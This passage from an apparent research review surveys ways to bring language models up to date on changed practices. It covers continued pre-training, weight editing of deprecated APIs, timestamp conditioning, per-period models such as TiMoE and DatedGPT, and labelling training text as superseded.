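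The study also shows how an outdated test can make a successful update look like a failure. On an earlier set of questions about the most common type of lung cancer, accuracy fell from 32.7% to 23.2% after extended-matching training, but experts found that only 43.8% of the answers in that set still agreed with the current guideline. On liver cancer questions from the same source, where 92.2% of the answers still agreed, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 82.1%.

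### More training on recent text

The simplest way to update a model is *continued pre-training*, which resumes next-token training on newer text. It needs no list of changes, but it still trains the model to match the proportions of old and new practice in that text. In the earlier worked example, half of current programs follow the new practice, so training on current programs alone would move the model towards following it only about half the time. A developer would do better to select text that follows the new practice.

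In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) studied GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, on eight tasks such as working out an American politician's party from a tweet. Over five years, a model's score on that task could fall by up to 40 points. Continued pre-training on text from the target year helped only slightly, while fine-tuning on labelled examples from the right period helped much more. This is a reason to prefer training on examples of the desired answer, but most of the tasks were classification, so the study doesn't measure how today's models learn new practices.

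Researchers have also used feedback on a model's answers to teach it API changes. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* describes two such projects, CodeSync (2025) and ReCode (2026). CodeSync compared ordinary fine-tuning with three forms of preference training. The best of them raised a score for similarity to the correct code from 32.68 to 44.95, though many differences remained. ReCode used reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards and reported substantial gains on CodeUpdateArena, a benchmark where ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA had improved success rates by at most 6%.

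CodeUpdateArena consists of invented changes, such as adding a `reverse` parameter to NumPy's `argsort` function. The gains show that rewards can teach a model a new interface, but not how well rewards would work when the model has already trained on years of real examples of an old one.

### One set of weights for every version

A weight change affects everyone who uses the model, including people who still need the old practice. A model trained never to write `torch.lstsq` would be worse for someone maintaining a project on PyTorch 1.8. Neither EDAPIBench nor MUDAPIBench tests for this harm. Both take their programs from code that already used the new function, and both leave the old and new functions out of the checks for side effects. An edited model could therefore get perfect scores and still be unable to write the old call for a user who names an old version.

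Developers could check for this with the version-specific prompts described earlier. They could also train on those prompts so that the model learns when each form applies. With LoRA, they could store the added matrices separately and load them only for projects on the newer version. The studies tried none of these methods.

### The cost of each change

Changing the weights of small models takes little computing. An AdaLoRA-L edit took 3.8 seconds on average. Gradient Difference took 8.3 hours on one graphics processor for about 80 functions, or roughly six minutes per function. It used less than 14 gigabytes of memory on average, which a high-end consumer card can provide.

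The work around the training will probably take more effort than the training itself. Someone has to compile the changes, collect examples, and test the model for side effects after every update, since testing only the target functions would not have revealed AdaLoRA-L's collapse on HumanEval. The MUDAPIBench study trained on all its functions in a single round, so it doesn't show whether a second round would preserve the changes from the first. Retraining the original model on a longer list each time would avoid stacking one change on another, but it would take more work as the list grew.

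### From small models to large ones

Most of these results come from models with 1 to 3 billion weights, far smaller than today's leading models. The limited tests across model sizes gave fairly consistent results. AdaLoRA-L improved specificity at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, and extended matching was the best medical exercise at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion. But moderate size did not prevent breakdown under repeated edits, which also occurred in the 7-billion-weight models that Chhetri and colleagues tested.

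Larger models might separate pieces of knowledge more cleanly, which would reduce side effects, but they have also had much more later training, which a crude update could undo. Neither possibility has been tested on a frontier model. In the cancer-staging test, the trained 4-billion-weight model scored 64.8%, nearly matching the 65.1% scored by OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 without special training. The test doesn't show how much GPT-5.4 would gain from the same exercises.

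A more immediate obstacle is that all the methods in these studies need access to a model's weights, which users of a closed model don't have. A hospital or software company can use these methods on an open model that it runs itself, but with a closed model it has to either rely on the developer or correct the outdated practice without changing the weights.

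## Dating the training data and setting the model's date

The weight changes in the previous section push a model towards one practice for all its users. Developers could instead keep both old and new practices in the weights and choose between them by date. In *timestamp conditioning*, they label each training document with its date so that users can ask for an answer as of a particular year. Someone maintaining a program from 2020 and someone starting a new one could then use the same model.

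### What a date adds

An ordinary model learns P(answer | question), the probability of an answer given only the question. Timestamp conditioning aims at P(answer | question, date). The two are related:

P(answer | question) = sum over all dates of P(date | question) × P(answer | question, date)

P(date | question) is the share of the relevant text that comes from each date. Without a date, then, the model averages over every year in its corpus and gives more weight to the years in which people wrote more. In the earlier example, ten years of text follow the old practice, and half of the text from the next two years follows the new one. The average is

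10/12 × 0 + 2/12 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083

If the model conditions on the question being about the latest year, only that year's text affects its prediction, and the probability of the new practice rises to 0.5 without any change to the corpus.

### A year in front of every text

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, tested a simple way to date training data. They further trained T5, a Google model that fills in blanks in text, on news articles from 2010 to 2018, with a million from each year. They put a label such as "year: 2014" in front of each input.

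The comparison models were one trained on the same articles without labels and nine trained on a single year each. One test covered facts that change, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's club (Real Madrid in 2012, Juventus in 2019). In the other, the models filled in names and dates missing from news sentences. The scores are F1, which here measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

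| Model | Weights | Changing facts, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2019–20 | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 737 million | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
| One model per year | 6.6 billion in all | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| Year label | 737 million | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |

The date label helped a little, correcting some answers that were right for a different year. Asked where Marissa Mayer worked in 2011, the undated model answered Yahoo, her later and more newsworthy employer, while the dated model correctly answered Google. The gain was greater in larger models. On changing facts, the label made no difference to a model with 110 million weights but added 2.1 points at 11 billion.

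The dated model scored better for 2019–20 because it was better at carrying forward answers that hadn't changed. No model could give an answer that had changed after training. As the year in the label moved further into the future, the dated model's confidence fell faster for facts that had changed before than for other facts. If the same happened with practices, a model might become less sure of a library call than of a theorem, which would make low confidence a more useful trigger for a search.

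Dates also reduced the training needed to update the model. Dhingra and colleagues took the model trained with dates and trained it further on an equal mix of 2019 and older news. After 10,000 steps, it matched a model retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps, with little loss on the earlier years. The model trained without dates also learned the 2019 news, but it got worse on 2010–18.

### A separate model for each period

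Developers can also train a separate model for each period, with no text from after that period. Most of this work comes from people who test forecasts, because they can't use a model that has learned what happened in 2020 to test fairly whether anyone could have predicted it in 2019.

Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024), in *Time Machine GPT*, trained twelve small models, one for each year from 2011 to 2022. They trained each on 2.5 billion tokens of news and Wikipedia, using the Wikipedia pages as they stood on 31 December of that year. Larger series followed. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, also trained such models to hold a conversation. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, used about 100 billion tokens for each model. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) lists the sizes of the ChronoGPT series, from He and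 colleagues.

| Series | Models | Weights in each | Training text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Machine GPT | 12 | 117 million | 2011 to 2022 |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | 26 | 1.55 billion | 1999 to 2024 |
| DatedGPT | 12 | 1.3 billion | 2013 to 2024 |

Drinkall and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, training their 2022 model further on text from an earlier year. The model kept traces of its original training. When the added text came from two years before a national leader took office, it recognised the leader's name much more easily than a model trained only on text from that time. It also recognised "COVID-19" when the added text came from before the pandemic. Further training on newer text presumably leaves traces of older practice in the same way.

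The later stages of training can also introduce knowledge from the wrong period, because people or current models write the example answers. Yan and colleagues avoided this by building their examples from each year's documents. Every question and answer could use only words from the source document, plus a fixed list of connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions.

The Time Machine GPT models are too weak for practical use. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they scored about 25%, the same as guessing. DatedGPT is more capable, and its average score on a set of general tests varied only from 39.4 to 41.8 across the years shown. But each model took about 2,000 hours of computing on an A100 graphics processor, and training a large commercial model twelve times would take far more.

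A more basic objection is that a cutoff excludes later text but leaves in the earlier text that reflects outdated norms. If the newest model in a series learns from everything written up to its cutoff, it is an ordinary model, and in the worked example it would still give the new practice a probability of 8.3%. Such a series could show what a programmer would probably have written in 2015, but to make current practice more likely, each model would have to learn mainly from text written in its own period.

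### Experts chosen by date

Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, did train on separate periods. They divided 100 billion tokens of web text from 2013 to 2024 into six slices of two years and trained a model with 480 million weights, an *expert*, on each. For a question about a given year, the system switches off every expert from a later period and combines the predictions of the rest:

P(next token) = sum over the remaining experts of *w* × P(next token | that expert)

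The *w*s are shares that add up to one. They can be equal, or a small trained network can set them for each input. In the most successful version, the experts were also trained further as part of the combination.

Faro and colleagues wrote 10,063 multiple-choice questions whose wrong options include answers from the past and the future. The best versions of their system, which combines six experts, were about 3% more accurate than ordinary 3-billion-weight models given the year in the prompt. The experts hold 2.9 billion weights in total, nearly as many as those models, though Faro and colleagues describe the experts as much smaller. On general tests, the system scored 5.6% lower than one 480-million-weight model trained on all the text, probably because each expert was trained on only a fraction of it.

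Switching off later experts keeps the practice of 2022 out of answers about 2016, but older practices can still affect answers about 2024, which use all six experts. The worked example also covers six two-year periods. If the experts had equal shares, five would give the new practice a probability of zero and the last would give it 0.5, for an average of 8.3%, the same as without dividing the data. Using only the expert for the year in question would give 50%, but would lose everything the other five had learned. A trained network could settle somewhere in between, and Faro and colleagues do report fewer answers from the past.

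### Training in chronological order

A developer can also train a single undivided model on the oldest text first. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) did this with 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion weights on one month at a time, and in some runs mixed in text from earlier months to limit forgetting.

They then tested how well each model predicted the official documentation of two Python libraries as it stood around the date the model had reached. The table shows the results relative to a model trained on all the months together. Lower is better, and zero means the two models did equally well.

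| Text used each month | PyTorch documentation | NumPy documentation |
|---|---|---|
| New month only | −0.002 | 0.070 |
| Half new, half from earlier months | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.119 | 0.038 |

Keeping old text in the training data helped with NumPy, an older library that changes slowly, and with answers about mathematics. It hurt with PyTorch and Stack Overflow answers. The right amount of old text therefore depends on how fast the field changes, and no single amount is right for a general model. These scores measure how well the model predicts existing text, not which function it would write. Li and colleagues leave adding timestamps to future work.

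In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) combined the two ideas in a smaller experiment. They invented 25,000 people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024, and trained models on the records in chronological or random order, with or without the year. Models trained in chronological order answered well about the latest period but lost the earlier facts, and then needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact. Models trained on shuffled records with years could answer for any year.

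Models trained in chronological order learned very little about time from the year labels. A person rarely changes jobs between one record and the next, so the model could predict the employer without looking at the year. In random order, records with different employers appear close together, and only the year distinguishes them. A developer who wants a model that can answer as of any date should therefore mix the dates during training. Chronological order suits a developer who only wants the latest practice and expects to update the model often. Both findings come from invented records in which each person has one correct employer at a time, whereas old and new practices overlap for years.

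### Setting the date of a finished model

All these methods need a new round of training on dated text. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) examines what a developer can do with an existing model. It uses 20,148 questions built from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2, whose training data ran to September 2022, scored best against the answers for 2019.

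The researchers tried three ways to make the largest version, with 70 billion weights, answer as of 2022. One method put "as of year 2022, the answer is" after the question, along with five examples. Another fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers and no mention of a date. A third, adaptive method trained it to give the most recent answer it had learned for each question and to state that answer's year.

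| Method | F1 on 2022 answers | F1 on answers from any year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Date and examples in the prompt | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved the 2022 answers by up to 62%, a relative gain from 17.2 to 27.9. A prompt that included a date improved them nearly as much. The last column hardly changed, which suggests that the methods mostly affected which known answer the model chose. As a check, the researchers also fine-tuned a model on answers from random years, and this did not make it more current.

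Fine-tuning still has the advantage that users don't have to mention the date. It also worked on questions that were not in the training set. If the same held for practices, a developer could train a model on a few thousand known changes and get more current answers about changes that nobody had listed. The study didn't test this, and office-holders and sports results are very different from code. It was also harder to set the model to recent years. 2019 was the easiest of the years tested, probably because answers for that year had had more time to accumulate on the web.

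Setting the date back is also unreliable because a model's answer may include later information. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of asking when, as of 2019, the Tokyo Olympics were due to take place. The answer is 2020, but a model may output 2021 because its training data covers the postponement. Similarly, someone who asks for the password policy of 2010 could get later rules mixed in.

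### Stating a year and writing like it

Many developers put today's date in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. To measure the effect, van Adrichem and colleagues put "The current year is", followed by one of 351 years between 1900 and 2250, in the system prompt. They then asked the model what year it was, and separately used their grammar test to find the year its verb tenses implied.

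The best-known result comes from a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 trained to use a date in the system prompt. It stated the given year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. Results for other models varied widely.

| Model | Stated the given year | Tenses matched the given year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
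| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Changing the weights didn't make the model's stated year and its tenses agree either. The researchers fine-tuned eight copies of the small OLMo 2 model on text in which they had shifted every year by a fixed amount. All eight stated the shifted year to within one year, but the tenses matched exactly in only one copy. Targeted edits to the weights could change the stated year or the tenses, but no edit changed both.

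A model that correctly says it is 2026 may therefore still write as if it were several years earlier. Coding habits are probably more like verb tenses than like a stated date, because a model learns both habits and tenses from words that occur together in huge amounts of text. If so, putting the date in the system prompt will do little to correct outdated practices. The finding that models gain almost nothing from a library's version number in the prompt is consistent with this.

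But van Adrichem and colleagues tested only grammar, not code or advice. They counted only exact matches, and most of the years they tested were far from any the model could have learned about. In the small OLMo 2 model, the year implied by the tenses always stayed between 2019 and 2030. A prompt could work within that range, and one that gave the year as 2029 shifted the tenses to exactly 2029. A user who needs current practice usually needs a shift of only a few years.

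A date also seems to work better inside a question about a particular fact. Hossain and colleagues recovered the newer name in most of their conflicts this way, and Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) partly explain how in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They gave four models prompts such as "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and blocked or swapped parts of the models' internal activity. The year affected the answer both by changing how the model represented Ronaldo and by acting directly at the point where the model produces the next word. The study covers only questions that the models answered correctly, so it shows only how a date works when it succeeds. A request for a login page names no person or office for which the answer changes by year, so the date may have less to act on.

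### Which date a document has

Labeling a corpus by date requires knowing when the text was written, which is often unknown. Faro and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both used the *crawl date*, the date when a program saved the page. Yan and colleagues point out that a page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s. The crawl date is good enough for keeping later text out, since a page can't contain anything from after the crawl, but it is much less useful for picking out current practice. Suppose 60% of the pages with the latest crawl date are older pages that follow the old practice. In the worked example, the new practice would then make up only 20% of the text with that label, instead of 50%.

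News articles and Wikipedia revisions have better dates, which is why Drinkall and colleagues used them, but there isn't enough of either to train a large model. At Drinkall and colleagues' ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, a model with 70 billion weights would need 1.4 trillion dated tokens for each period. Forum posts and code changes also have dates, but copying makes these misleading. When someone pastes the 2009 version of Hadoop's faulty function into a new project, the file gets today's date instead of 2009.

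Researchers can estimate a document's date when it is missing. The survey *It's High Time* (2025) describes programs that compare a document's vocabulary with that of different periods, and a tool called Carbon Date that looks for a page's first appearance in tweets, web archives and search engines. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) reports better estimates from combining several search models, each specialised in one period, than from using a single model for the whole range.

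Estimating dates from wording could restore the right date to an undated copy of an old page, but with code the method risks being circular. A program that has learned that `torch.lstsq` is typical of 2020 may date a file to 2020 because it contains that call, even if someone wrote the file last week. The label would then describe the file's style rather than its age. Such labels might help separate old practice from new, but they would no longer show what people were writing in a given year.

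Even when a text's publication date is correct, the text may be about a different time. For example, a recent article on the history of password rules may quote the 1985 standard at length. In the news data that Dhingra and colleagues used, only about 4% of sentences named a year between 2010 and 2018, so the article's date was usually the only information the model had about the time a sentence described.

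### Labelling text as superseded

Even perfect dates would not solve the main problem, because they show what was common at a given time, not what was right. In the worked example, a model asked to answer for the latest year uses the new practice at most half the time. If only 40% of programmers had switched, a model with greedy decoding would always choose the old practice, however accurate its dates. Norms change this way, with experts switching first and everyone else following years later. Dates also can't distinguish a Queensland agency from an American one asking in the same year.

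A developer could instead label text by whether its advice still holds. An old program that calls `torch.lstsq` might carry this label:

```text
status: superseded
applies to: PyTorch 1.2 to 1.8
replaced by: torch.linalg.lstsq (PyTorch 1.9, June 2021)
```

In the worked example, 1,100 programs would be labeled "superseded" and 100 "current". A model that learned the distinction perfectly would use the new practice every time someone asked for current code, even though it appears in only one program in twelve. Unlike a model that had unlearned the old call, it could still write that call for a project on PyTorch 1.8. Ahmed and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, since models followed a document's end date in the prompt much better than its publication date.

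The studies discussed here did not train a model on such labels. The closest design is in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), which put the name of the source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. The model learned to predict the document but not the label. Models trained only on labelled text did worse when used without a label, so the last 10% of training used unlabelled text.

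Short requests may remain a weak point. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, but not from a longer one. Few users would think to add a label to a short prompt like "Write a login page", but a developer could add "status: current" to every request automatically and change it only when the user names an older version.

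Someone also has to decide what counts as superseded. For deprecated functions, a program could do most of the labelling from the same dated list of changes that a tester needs. But many files would need labels on individual lines, such as those in Android apps that keep both the old call and the new one. Someone who knows the field would have to label rules written in ordinary prose. If a norm changes after training, examples of the old norm are still labelled "current" in the training data, so asking for current practice would produce the outdated one until the developer relabels the text and retrains the model.
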